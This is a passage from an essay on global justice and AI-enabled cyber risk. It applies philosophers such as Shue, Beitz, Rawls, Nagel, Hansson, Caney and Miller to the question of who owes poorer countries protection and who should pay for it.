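The argument holds only if the head start is long enough to matter. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models in Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

Before the forecast, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out on 13 May that the model was generally available. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, though, OpenAI could still watch for misuse and close accounts.

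Open-weight models took a few months longer. In early June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, estimated that they were perhaps five to seven months behind the leading models (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly below the frontier.

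Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with the June frontier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on simulated corporate networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither model completed the hardest. Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing its parameters in November (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but the model still refused none of AISI's tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

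The most worrying part of Anthropic's forecast, a comparable model outside any developer's control, therefore came true about a month before the window opened. It is still unclear whether "many" companies will catch up as predicted, since only two have done so in these tests. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that a September index by the consultancy Booz Allen gave Mythos 80 points, against 49 for Grok 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Booz Allen expected most of the other 17 models it tested to catch up within six months. It also found that a Claude Sonnet model, which scored only 13 by itself, could perform comparably to Mythos when connected to software that organises hacking tools. Restricting the strongest model may therefore gain less time than comparisons between models suggest.

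Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about seven months before the release of Kimi's parameters, and the organisations added in June had about five. Defenders who applied when Anthropic expanded its verification programme on 6 October had about a month at most. In that time, defenders had to find flaws, write patches and get them installed. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to respond to a disease but doesn't cure it.

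Since November, attackers have been able to download a model of similar strength to Mythos 5, so the case for keeping Mythos 5 from a vetted agency in a poorer country is weak. The head-start argument still applies to Anthropic's more capable models.

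## The case that poorer countries are owed a fair share of protection

Under the head-start argument, applicants rank by how many people they would protect. The argument gives a hospital at the bottom of the ranking no grounds to complain that it has been wronged. But several philosophers have given reasons to think that the people who rely on such a hospital could complain that they have been wronged, because others owe them protection from serious harm.

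If OpenAI's $1 billion for frontline defenders is charity, OpenAI may help only American water companies, and a health ministry in Angola has no grounds to object. But if justice entitles Angolans to some protection, whoever owes it to them must provide it or justify any delay.

### Security as a basic right

Henry Shue, an American philosopher, wrote *Basic Rights* (1980) against the view that people have real rights not to be tortured or silenced but can only hope to be fed. For Shue, a moral right supports a justified demand that society guarantee the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats, meaning common and predictable dangers that a society can do something about. A right is basic when people cannot enjoy any other right without it. The argument has three steps:

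1. Everyone has a right to something.
2. Whatever that something is, people need certain other things in order to enjoy it as a right.
3. Everyone therefore has a right to those other things too.

People need physical security to enjoy their other rights. A law may grant freedom of assembly, but if gangs beat up everyone who attends a meeting, nobody enjoys that freedom. Anyone who accepts even one right therefore has reason to accept a right to security.

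It is less obvious that cyber harm counts. Shue's opening chapter, *Security and Subsistence*, describes physical security as freedom from murder, torture, mayhem, rape and assault, a list that doesn't include stolen patient records or emptied bank accounts. But Shue defends subsistence by the same steps, and subsistence includes clean water, adequate food and basic preventive health care. Ransomware that closes a clinic, or an intrusion that stops a water treatment plant, directly threatens these. The argument therefore covers hospitals and waterworks, along with the power and payment systems they need to run, but it gives much weaker support for protecting an online shop.

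Everyone has a right to security. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considered whether people need security to enjoy any rights at all. A government that believes they do could use this premise to justify putting its own citizens' security first and keeping the strongest defensive models at home. But a government that invokes the right for Americans can't dismiss the same claim from Ghanaians.

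### What a developer or a wealthy state would have to do

Shue attaches three duties to every basic right: to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to aid those who have lost it. Human rights lawyers use a similar set, the duties to respect, protect and fulfil, which CESR's *Legal Duties* applies to civil and economic rights alike. Lichtenberg (2010) observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”* that no one disputes the duty to avoid harm. Philosophers do disagree about whether duties to aid exist at all.

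One of Shue's examples shows why avoiding deliberate harm is not enough. In an isolated village, a farmer who grows a quarter of its beans signs a contract to grow flowers for export instead, and receives machinery that replaces hired labourers. Bean prices soar, wages fall, and the poorest families can no longer buy enough food. Neither the farmer nor the flower company intended this. Shue concludes that someone should have had the job of preventing contracts with such effects.

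Releasing a powerful model can resemble signing that contract. The developer wants customers, but criminals it has never met misuse the model, and a hospital thousands of kilometres away closes. Even if the developer owes nothing for creating the risk, which some people dispute, someone still has to protect the hospital. Its own government is responsible first, but Malawi cannot license or inspect a model built in San Francisco, while the US government can, as its export order of June 2026 showed. The state where the developer is based therefore has part of the duty to protect, because no other state can carry out that part.

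The duty to aid is harder to assign. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, compare two views of who holds it. On the institutional view, a person's own state must act first. If it fails, the duty passes to wealthier states and then to whoever can help, including companies that control the technology. On the interactional view, everyone has the duty from the start but may choose how to carry it out. A company should do its fair share, and possibly more when others do nothing.

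Neither view entitles a hospital to an account with a particular model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they leave the means open. When spreading a technology would be dangerous, its developer can provide tools or services instead. Restricted access can therefore be just, as long as patches, warnings and finished tools reach the people left out. This condition is stricter than the head-start argument's because it must be met for each country, however many people are protected elsewhere.

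Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, accepts the right to subsistence but argues that guaranteeing basic rights to everyone, as Shue demands, would require a world government. Its coercive power would undermine other rights that Shue's argument supports. A defender of Shue can reply that treaties and international agencies already provide some protection across borders without a world government. This protection is less reliable than Shue's definition requires, but much better than none.

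### Beitz, Singer and the priority view

Shue's argument sets a minimum standard. Charles Beitz defended a more demanding one by extending John Rawls's theory of justice beyond the single society Rawls designed it for.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. The rules they would choose include the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that the people choosing should not know their nationality either. They would then want to share the world's natural resources, even if countries never traded. Since countries do trade, lend and live under common economic rules, Beitz argued, the world is a system of cooperation to which the difference principle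 applies. The least advantaged are then the worst-off people in the world, whatever their country.

Beitz's argument from trade applies well to software. A clinic in Malawi and a hospital in Ohio may run the same operating system, with the same flaws, and pay the same vendor. On Beitz's view, the Ohio hospital may have better protection only if the arrangement that produces it does more for the worst-off than any alternative. Giving the vendor an early start could pass that test, since the clinic and the hospital both need its patches. OpenAI's half-price offer to American counties would probably fail it, because cheaper access in Mississippi does little for anyone in Angola. One awkward consequence of the argument is that a country with few links to the world economy would have a weaker claim, however great its need. Beitz later relied less on trade and more on the equal moral standing of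 persons.

The argument from luck does not depend on what caused the gap between rich and poor countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country, and children do not choose where they are born. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those who are better off through luck have a reason to reduce the gap. Critics such as Robert Nozick accept that birth is a matter of luck but deny that bad luck alone gives anyone an enforceable claim on others.

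In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argues that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and save the child, even if their clothes get muddy. He generalises this into the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. A stronger version requires us to help until we would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. Singer holds that distance makes no difference in itself, and neither does the fact that others could help too. His argument does not depend on a theory of international institutions.

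Under the weaker version, much depends on what helping would sacrifice. Reserving $10 million of OpenAI's $1 billion for hospitals in poorer countries would take 1% of the fund, which is hard to call a significant sacrifice. But if attackers stole a model that had been shared with those hospitals, they could do enormous harm to other people. Singer's principle therefore gives strong support to sharing patches and paying technicians, and less certain support to sharing the most dangerous models. The principle also creates a duty to help without necessarily giving any hospital a right to that help. Singer refuses to call such help charity because failing to give it is wrong, but that failure need not be an injustice to a particular hospital.

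Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that cost should usually be weighed against the benefit rather than judged as an absolute sum, and offer two historical examples. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, kept the obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died in births the instrument might have made safe. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, invented in 1959, without paying royalties. However, seat belts don't help attackers, so we can learn little from that example about tools that do.

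The priority view, or prioritarianism, gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Its best-known statement is Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture "Equality or Priority?". One can write the value of an outcome as the sum of *f*(*w*) over all people, where *w* is a person's well-being and *f* rises more and more slowly. If *f* is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, while raising someone from 100 to 103 adds only about 0.15. The choice of *f* is a moral judgement, and the priority view alone does not determine how steeply the value of a gain should fall as well-being rises.

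Parfit distinguished the priority view from a belief in equality. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June, access to them became equal, but this made no clinic in Malawi safer. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to say that the switch-off improved things in one respect. The priority view doesn't imply this, because under it a gap between rich and poor countries matters only as a sign that poor people could gain more.

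### The treaty argument

Governments have already promised some of this in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), a 1966 UN treaty. Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Under Article 2(1), each party undertakes to work towards realising the treaty's rights progressively, both on its own and through international assistance and cooperation, to the maximum of its available resources.

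In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) conclude from the two articles that closing the AI divide is a duty of cooperation, not charity. They propose four tests of whether an arrangement is just: who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether it builds capacity. The 2026 cyber programmes do poorly on all four. No offer reserved anything for poorer countries, and a health office in Angola pays the standard price. The developers wrote the admission rules with some US government involvement, and OpenAI's training pilot for public bodies was American.

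The argument has legal gaps. The United States, home to both companies, signed the covenant in 1977 but has not ratified it, so it is not legally bound by the terms. The covenant also places duties on states, not directly on companies. Its terms "progressively" and "available resources" set no amount that a poorer country could demand. The argument is stronger against states that ratified the covenant, such as Germany and Japan. Both appear on the Financial Times' list of countries with organisations in Project Glasswing. They could hardly hand over Anthropic's model, but they could share fixes and fund response teams. The same article of the covenant also protects the interests of authors and inventors, so the right to benefit from science does not include a right to take the product for free.

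### Why Rawls and Nagel limit duties abroad

Rawls rejected Beitz's extension. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined two countries that start with equal wealth and equal populations. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich. If both chose freely, Rawls saw no justification for taxing the first to support the second, which a global difference principle would do indefinitely.

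In a similar example about security, two middle-income countries have the same budget, but one spends ten years training network defenders while the other builds stadiums. It seems unfair to make the careful country pay again whenever the other suffers an attack. Critics answer that few poor countries chose their position, and that their residents, including children, had even less choice. Rawls thought that a society's political culture explained most of its wealth. Beitz and others give more weight to the rules of trade and finance, which rich countries largely wrote.

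Rawls still recognised a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the political traditions, skills and often the technology to run just or decent institutions. Under this duty, rich countries must help until a society can manage its own affairs, and may then stop even if large inequalities remain. In cyber defence, this points to helping a country establish a working incident response team and train technicians, rather than giving it permanent access to the newest model.

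Thomas Nagel argues for a similar limit on different grounds in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). He argues that a state forces its members to obey laws and claims to act in their name, so it must justify to them any arbitrary inequalities those laws produce. No world body has that kind of authority over individuals, so people owe full socioeconomic justice only to their fellow citizens. On this view, a US administration may have to explain to people in Mississippi why Ohio got more help, but it owes people in Angola no comparable explanation.

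The export order challenges this reasoning because it deliberately excluded people who had no vote in the United States. Nagel considered a parallel case, immigration law. He argued that a state enforces this law against foreigners without asking them to accept it as their own, so it need only avoid violating their basic human rights. Critics see coercion in both cases and think that anyone subject to it deserves a justification.

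Even so, Nagel thought we owe something to people in every country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him on "some minimal concern we owe to fellow human beings threatened with starvation" and similar dangers. He also held that basic rights against violence and duties of rescue from immediate danger apply everywhere, with or without shared institutions. On this view, a developer that finds a flaw in hospital software and learns that criminals are about to use it would have to warn the hospital's defenders, wherever they are. A wealthy state able to restore a disabled water system abroad would have a strong duty to help.

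The two camps therefore disagree mainly about what poorer countries can claim once they have basic security. Many still lack it, including the countries in Western and Central Africa that had no working response team in 2024. Helping them set one up fits both Rawls's duty of assistance and Beitz's principle.

### Dividing 100 units of defensive access

A duty to share does not determine how much each country should get. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies as unresolved whether every state should get an equal amount, shares should be allocated per person, or the least developed countries should get more help, sooner. These approaches can lead to very different allocations.

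Suppose a developer has 100 units of defensive access to divide between two countries of 20 million people each. Each unit protects one hospital, waterworks or similar organisation by giving it a year's use of a defensive model and help in acting on the results. The rich country has 200 such organisations and already protects 100 of them, so it could use 100 units. The poor country has 100 and protects 10, so it could use 90. Each organisation serves 100,000 people in either country, so half the people in the poor country are not served by one at all. Since a unit protects the same number of people in either country, the number of people protected can't determine how to divide the units.

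| Rule | Units for the rich country | Units for the poor country | Share of organisations protected, rich country | Share of organisations protected, poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the highest bidder | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 75% | 60% |
| Guaranteed minimum of 40%, the rest sold | 70 | 30 | 85% | 40% |
| Priority to the less protected country | 40 | 60 | 70% | 70% |
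| Priority to the people with the worst lives overall | 10 | 90 | 55% | 100% |

Equal shares are simple, but they don't account for how much protection each country already has. They also depend on whether one counts countries or people. If the poor country had 60 million people, equal shares per person would give it 75 units instead of 50.

The effect of a guaranteed minimum depends almost entirely on where it is set. A minimum of 10% would require nothing in this example, because both countries already meet it. A minimum of 70% would use up all 100 units and produce the same division as priority to the less protected country. Shue's argument suggests a minimum high enough to keep water and basic health care running, while Rawls would set it at the level where a country can look after itself.

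Priority to the worst off has two rows because a country's networks can be badly protected without its people being badly off in general. Parfit's view concerns people's lives as a whole, so if nearly everyone in the poor country would still be poorer than nearly everyone in the rich one after full protection, the poor country keeps its priority until it can use no more units. This priority can be outweighed because the weight on poorer people is limited. For example, if the weight were two and a unit protected three times as many people in the rich country, the unit would go to the rich country.

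All these figures hold only if the poor country can use what it gets. If only 30 of its unprotected organisations had someone able to act on the findings, equal shares would waste 20 units, the two priority rules would waste 30 and 60, and the guaranteed minimum of 40% would waste none. A developer who took priority seriously would then offer fewer units and pay for technicians to act on the findings.

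The guaranteed minimum has the broadest support of the three rules. Rawls and Nagel can accept one for basic security, and people who follow Beitz can treat it as the first part of what is owed. Equal shares of access have little support from any of these philosophers, because they care about what protection does for people rather than whether everyone has the same number of accounts.

### What states could share, and why they might agree

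Dennis and colleagues separate three things that AI companies and their home countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and skilled people; access to finished systems; and money earned from AI. For a district hospital, access is the most direct of these, but it may be the least useful on its own. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost around $18 a month, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Money is more flexible, since a hospital can spend it on backups or a second technician. Countries could also raise some of it themselves through the token tax that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose in *Position* (2026), which governments would collect where people use AI rather than where companies host it.

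Governments that reject every argument from justice may still have strategic reasons to share. Dennis and colleagues identify collective security as one such reason, because giving others defensive cyber capabilities can stop attacks that would otherwise spread across borders. A criminal who takes over a poorly defended network in one country can use it to attack others, so an American bank has some interest in the security of a Ghanaian university. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent in space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

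Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats it as a way to persuade countries far from the frontier to join a safety treaty, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers why the United States might offer money or monitored access to private models in return for agreements that serve its interests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes the argument that everyone bears some risk from AI and so should share in its benefits, but also that many international agreements are deals, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which roughly speaking pays countries for access to their genetic resources.

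Malawi would probably gain little by bargaining for protection, because it has no frontier AI developer to restrain and little influence that a large power needs. India could bargain for much more because of its market and its engineers. Countries acting from self-interest therefore tend to help poorer countries that have something to offer or whose weaknesses endanger others, whereas the arguments from justice give the strongest claim to those with the least protection.

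Promises of help may also fail. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's long-standing aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure recipients, and that a country that has planned around a benefit can end up more vulnerable if the provider withdraws it. A hospital that had replaced its own monitoring with a donated model would have had neither during the shutdown of June 2026. If rich countries owe protection, they also owe the hospital enough notice and support to keep running when the model stops.

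## The case that those who create the risk should pay for protection

Shue, Beitz and Singer start from what people in poorer countries lack, but one can also start from the risks that others impose on them. A developer whose model makes attacks easier puts people all over the world at risk. Most of them never agreed to this, and many gain little from the model. Those who created the risk should therefore pay for protection against it, much as a factory that pollutes a river should pay to clean it.

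This argument doesn't seem to depend on a theory of fair shares. Someone who agrees with Nagel that Americans don't owe Angolans equal treatment can still think that an American company must not endanger Angolans for profit. If the argument is sound, developers who fund cyber defence abroad are paying what they owe, and they can't limit that funding to the water companies they would most like to help.

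### When it is acceptable to put someone at risk

Nobody could respect an absolute right never to be put at risk. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' risk of death. If each resident had a veto, nobody could drive, and drivers could veto the residents' coal fires. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore treats the right as a default that gives way under certain conditions. He first proposed these conditions in 2003, and reaches them by testing a series of rules on awkward cases.

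Risk analysts usually accept a risk when its total benefits exceed the total expected harm. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical factory has a gas leak that only one repairman can fix, and he has a 90% chance of dying if he goes in. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so an analyst who minimises the total has to send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send the repairman in because it would be unfair to him. The head-start argument also relies on a total, the number of people protected, so people who carry more than their share of the danger can similarly object that it is unfair to them.

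The opposite rule would allow a risk only if the activity's benefit to each person exposed outweighs the risk to them. This would stop all traffic, since a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit the people it endangers. Hansson repairs the rule by allowing people to exchange risks, so I may expose you to the risk of my driving because you may expose me to yours. The exchange can also be indirect. You may live beside a factory whose product you never buy, while someone far away lives beside the factory that makes what you do buy. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole system of risk-taking benefits each person.

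A system of risk-taking can benefit everyone and still be unfair. In a society with two classes, for example, the upper class might live in safety while the lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a condition of justice. His final rule lets people impose a risk on someone only within a fair system of risk-taking that leaves her better off. The person at risk can demand a fair share of the advantages as well as a net gain.

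### A bank customer in Malawi

Suppose a market trader in Malawi keeps her savings in a small local bank and doesn't use AI herself. AI still affects her, because it lets criminals attack her bank more easily and lets the company that makes her phone's operating system fix flaws faster. Suppose also that AI-enabled attacks add $6 a year to her expected losses, while better patches and fraud detection save her $4 and she gains $1 from cheaper goods and services. On these invented figures, she is $1 a year worse off. We can therefore conclude, without a theory of fair shares, that the system does not work to her advantage and her exposure fails Hansson's test.

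Now suppose better patches save the trader $6, so she comes out $1 ahead. A bank customer in Ohio faces the same attacks, but her bank refunds most of her losses and she gains $300 a year from AI at work. The trader's position resembles that of the lower class in Hansson's example. To object on her behalf, we have to say what share of the advantages would be fair, which brings back the disagreement between Beitz and Nagel. The argument can avoid that disagreement only when people end up worse off overall.

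The trader has a right by default not to be put at risk, and under Hansson's test a shared social system is what would justify overriding it. A critic could object that the test does not apply between California and Malawi because they do not belong to one social system. But in that case the developer lacks that justification for putting the trader at risk.

The trader's exposure could become acceptable without the developer withdrawing the model if someone paid for better defences at her bank and refunded what thieves still took. Hansson's test does not determine who should pay, but philosophers have worked on that question for climate change for decades.

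### Three principles for dividing the cost

The most familiar principle is that those who contributed to a problem should pay for it. Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), compares it to the rule that children clean up their own mess. If one party has imposed costs on others without their consent, the people harmed may demand that it carry extra burdens, at least until it has given up the unfair advantage it took. Shue's principle goes further than the "polluter pays" principle that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1974, which Shue reads as requiring only that prices include the cost of future pollution. For AI, the OECD's principle would support a charge on new models, while Shue's would also cover harm from models already released.

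Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, discusses a second principle, that those who benefit should pay. Under this principle, someone who benefits from a policy that harms third parties has a duty to stop following it or to deal with the harm, even if someone else chose the policy. Philosophers turned to this principle because the people who burned coal in the nineteenth century are dead, while their descendants still live in the rich societies they built. The difficulty, for Caney, is that without industrialisation different people would have met and had children, so today's Belgians would not exist and can't be better off because of it. This difficulty hardly arises for AI, since the people who profited from the models of 2026 were alive before anyone built them.

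A third principle holds that those with the most resources should normally contribute most to a common task, whoever caused the problem. Shue shows why an equal percentage can be unfair. In his example, three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 each give up a third, which leaves the poorest with $600 in a place where nobody can survive on less than $750. He therefore favours rates that rise with wealth.

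Shue pairs these ideas with a guaranteed minimum, under which people who lack essentials should not have to pay even for their own cooperation. Rich countries that want Malawi to secure its networks so that criminals can't use them to attack others should pay for the work.

### A bill for $100 million

The principles can give very different results. Imagine that protecting banks and hospitals in poorer countries costs $100 million. Developer A released an open-weight model that criminals use heavily, but earned little from it. Developer B runs a popular paid service with better safeguards. A wealthy state approved both releases and taxes the profits. A contributed 60 per cent of the risk, B 30 per cent and the state 10 per cent. Their shares of the gains are 30, 50 and 20 per cent, and their shares of the means to pay are 5, 15 and 80 per cent.

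| How the parties divide the bill | Developer A | Developer B | Wealthy state |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | $60m | $30m | $10m |
| By gain | $30m | $50m | $20m |
| By means, at the same rate for everyone | $5m | $15m | $80m |
| By means, at a rate that rises in step with wealth | $0.4m | $3.4m | $96.2m |
| Average of contribution, gain and means at a flat rate | $31.7m | $31.7m | $36.7m |
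| $60m by contribution, $40m by means at a flat rate | $38m | $24m | $38m |

Developer A would pay twelve times as much if the bill were divided by contribution rather than by means, while the state would pay an eighth as much. Both developers would therefore prefer to divide it by means, and the state by contribution. The political philosopher David Miller observes in *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) that negotiating governments tend to pick the principle of fairness that suits them best. He does not dismiss this as mere hypocrisy, because a government that argues from principle can no longer propose that everyone else act while it does nothing.

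The rate that rises with wealth puts almost the whole bill on the state, but Shue's reason for it is weak here because he wanted to keep poor people above subsistence, and neither developer is likely to fall below that level. His reason would matter if Malawi were a fourth party. Even with only 1% of the parties' combined means, Malawi would owe about $1 million at a flat rate, but the guaranteed minimum would exempt it from paying.

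The last row adapts Caney's own solution. Under it, polluters pay for what they emit beyond a fair quota. The most advantaged people cover harm from polluters who are dead, could not have known better or refuse to pay, and they build institutions that discourage future refusals. In the example, developers whom no court or treaty can reach account for $40 million of the risk. A, B and the state divide that part according to ability to pay and the rest according to contribution to the risk. This seems the most sensible of the six divisions because A and B still have a reason to make safer models, and the trader in Malawi stays protected even if another company won't pay.

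Caney's quota shows that the contribution principle leaves open how much harm a developer may cause before it owes anything. Some such limit is needed because every useful technology causes some harm. If each party could cause $20 million of harm without owing anything, A would owe $40 million, B $10 million and the state nothing, which leaves half the bill unpaid. Shue says his principles depend on no controversial theory of justice. That is plausible for the claim that A should pay more than B, but probably not for the exact amounts.

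Miller would exempt societies where poverty is endemic from the costs of tackling climate change, and ask all the others to give up the same amount of economic growth per person. If cyber defence were funded this way, Belgians would pay as much per person as Americans, although the main AI developers are American. Miller doubts that past emissions should decide who pays, partly because most of the people responsible for older emissions have died. That reason hardly applies to companies that released their models this year.

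### The criminal's part in the harm

Developers can object that they do not carry out the attacks and have at most left a tool within criminals' reach. The criminal chooses to attack, and many legal systems treat such a free choice as breaking the causal link between an earlier act and the harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts deliberately dropping a brick on a person from a high building with dropping one without checking whether anybody is below. Dropping it carelessly still puts people at risk. A developer that releases a dangerous model resembles a building owner who leaves loose bricks on the roof, knowing that vandals go up there every night. The vandals deserve most of the blame if they throw the bricks, but the owner deserves some for leaving the door unlocked.

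Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of reasoning. In a 1970 British case, *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, seven young offenders escaped from an island and damaged a yacht after the officers in charge of them had gone to bed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Office could be liable because the officers controlled the offenders and could foresee the damage. In 2005, by contrast, the US Congress protected gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Lawmakers can therefore choose whether others must pay for harm that a criminal causes.

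Control and foresight are also useful criteria for AI. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse and close accounts, so it resembles the officers. The developer of an open-weight model gave up that control by choosing to release the weights. Foresight is easy to show when a developer has published its own tests of what a model can do to a bank. But if courts relied on those tests, developers would have a reason to stop publishing them, so it would be better to base payments on independent tests.

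Paying for damage is also different from being punished for it. Shue accepts that it would be unfair to punish factory owners who could not have known that carbon dioxide was harmful, for example by charging them double damages. He still thinks they should pay, because telling others to clean up your mess treats them as servants. Caney finds this too harsh on people with a good excuse for their ignorance. AI developers in 2026 don't have that excuse, since they have warned about cyber misuse themselves.

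### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

If each developer could excuse itself by pointing out that criminals would have used another model, developers could all avoid responsibility for harm they caused together. Suppose two developers release equally capable models and criminals use them to steal $100 million a year. If only one had released its model, criminals would have used that one and stolen just as much. If neither had, criminals would have stolen $20 million, so the two releases together account for $80 million a year.

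Caney deals with such cases by treating polluters as a group. The group pays for the pollution it causes, and each member's share depends on how much it emitted. In the example, the two developers would split $80 million and owe nothing for the other $20 million.

Since November 2026, attackers have been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in most of the British tests. A developer that releases another model of that strength now adds less danger than the first developer did. How much a developer contributes should therefore depend partly on how long its model gave attackers capabilities they could not get elsewhere.

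### Credit for defences

Developers also find flaws, donate credits and block criminals, and it would be unfair to count only the harm they cause. But it matters who receives the protection. If a model prevents $200 million of losses in the United States and causes $5 million of losses in Malawi, the net gain is $195 million. On Hansson's test, that gain does not justify the harm, because the people who lose are not the people who gain. If the same developer's patches prevent $4 million of losses in Malawi, that amount should count, and the developer would owe the remaining $1 million.

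In debates about climate change, rich countries have similarly argued that poor countries also benefited from the medicines and machines of the industrial age. Shue replies that poor countries mostly paid for these benefits, often by going into debt. An Angolan health office that buys a model at the standard price has likewise paid for its benefits. But a developer can fairly ask for credit when it helps write a free patch that people install.

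### Harm that nobody can trace

A bank that loses money to fraud will rarely learn which model the criminals used, or whether they used one. Hansson compares two chemicals that each give cancer to five in a thousand people. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%, an increase that nobody could distinguish from chance in a group of a thousand. Hansson argues that such undetectable harm still matters. AI-enabled fraud often resembles the second case, because fraud was already common.

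This problem is serious for anyone who wants compensation after an attack, but less so for those who want developers to fund protection. A fund that pays for backups, patches and technicians can help every exposed bank without identifying which ones would otherwise have become victims. Developers could pay into it according to how well their models perform in tests of cyberattack skill and how widely available those models are. Payments based on detected misuse would work badly, because a developer could lower its bill by looking less carefully for misuse.

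Lawmakers may still refuse to make a whole group pay for harm that nobody can trace to particular members. Caney notes that the EU rejected this approach in its 2004 directive on environmental damage, which requires a link between a particular polluter and the damage. The amounts would also be rough estimates. Developer A could reasonably dispute whether its share of the risk was 60% or 40%, but could hardly argue that its share was zero.

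### Neglect by local governments

Some governments leave known flaws unpatched for years. Developers shouldn't have to pay for that neglect, but it is possible to separate it from the new risk they create. If a company upstream makes a river rise by a metre, it should pay to raise the village's flood wall by a metre, and the village should repair the old leaks itself.

Before attackers had capable models, a bank might have needed $50,000 of security a year but spent only $20,000. It now needs $80,000. Those who created the new risk owe the additional $30,000, and the bank or its government should cover the original $30,000 shortfall. If they can't afford to, the case for outside help with that shortfall rests on general duties of aid, not on anything the developers did. The bank's customers did not choose its budget, so their government's neglect is a poor reason to leave them unprotected.

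### When the people to blame cannot help

After a serious attack, the party most at fault may be the least able to repair the damage. Suppose a gang uses a developer's open-weight model to shut down the system that Malawi's banks use to pay each other. The gang is out of reach, and the developer has little money and no emergency team. A wealthy state that had nothing to do with the attack could restore the system within days.

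Miller's essay "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001) covers cases like this, using the term remedial responsibility for the special duty to put a bad situation right. Someone can have this duty because they caused the harm, are morally at fault, are able to help, or share a community with the victims. Miller does not rank these connections in a fixed order, so when they point to different people, we have to weigh them case by case. Ability depends both on how effectively someone can help and on how hard helping would be for them, since the strongest swimmer on a beach may also be afraid of the sea. In cyber defence, a small security firm may have the best engineers, while a finance ministry can more easily pay.

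Miller's approach allows the party that can help to act first and settle the cost with those at fault later. In this case the wealthy state would restore the payment system and then bill A. If the work cost $10 million and A was responsible for $6 million but could pay only $2 million, the state would bear the other $8 million, at least until A earned more.

In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that under Miller's theory, states that caused suffering and deserve blame for it may never have to put it right. The bill carries the same danger. Once a rich government has paid, it may not bother to pursue a developer that employs thousands of its voters. Brooks also points out that no international body makes responsible states help or holds the guilty ones to account. In *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (2011), Brooks later proposed splitting Miller's procedure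 into two tiers. An international fund could reduce the danger by collecting from developers before any attack, so that nobody has to pursue them afterwards.

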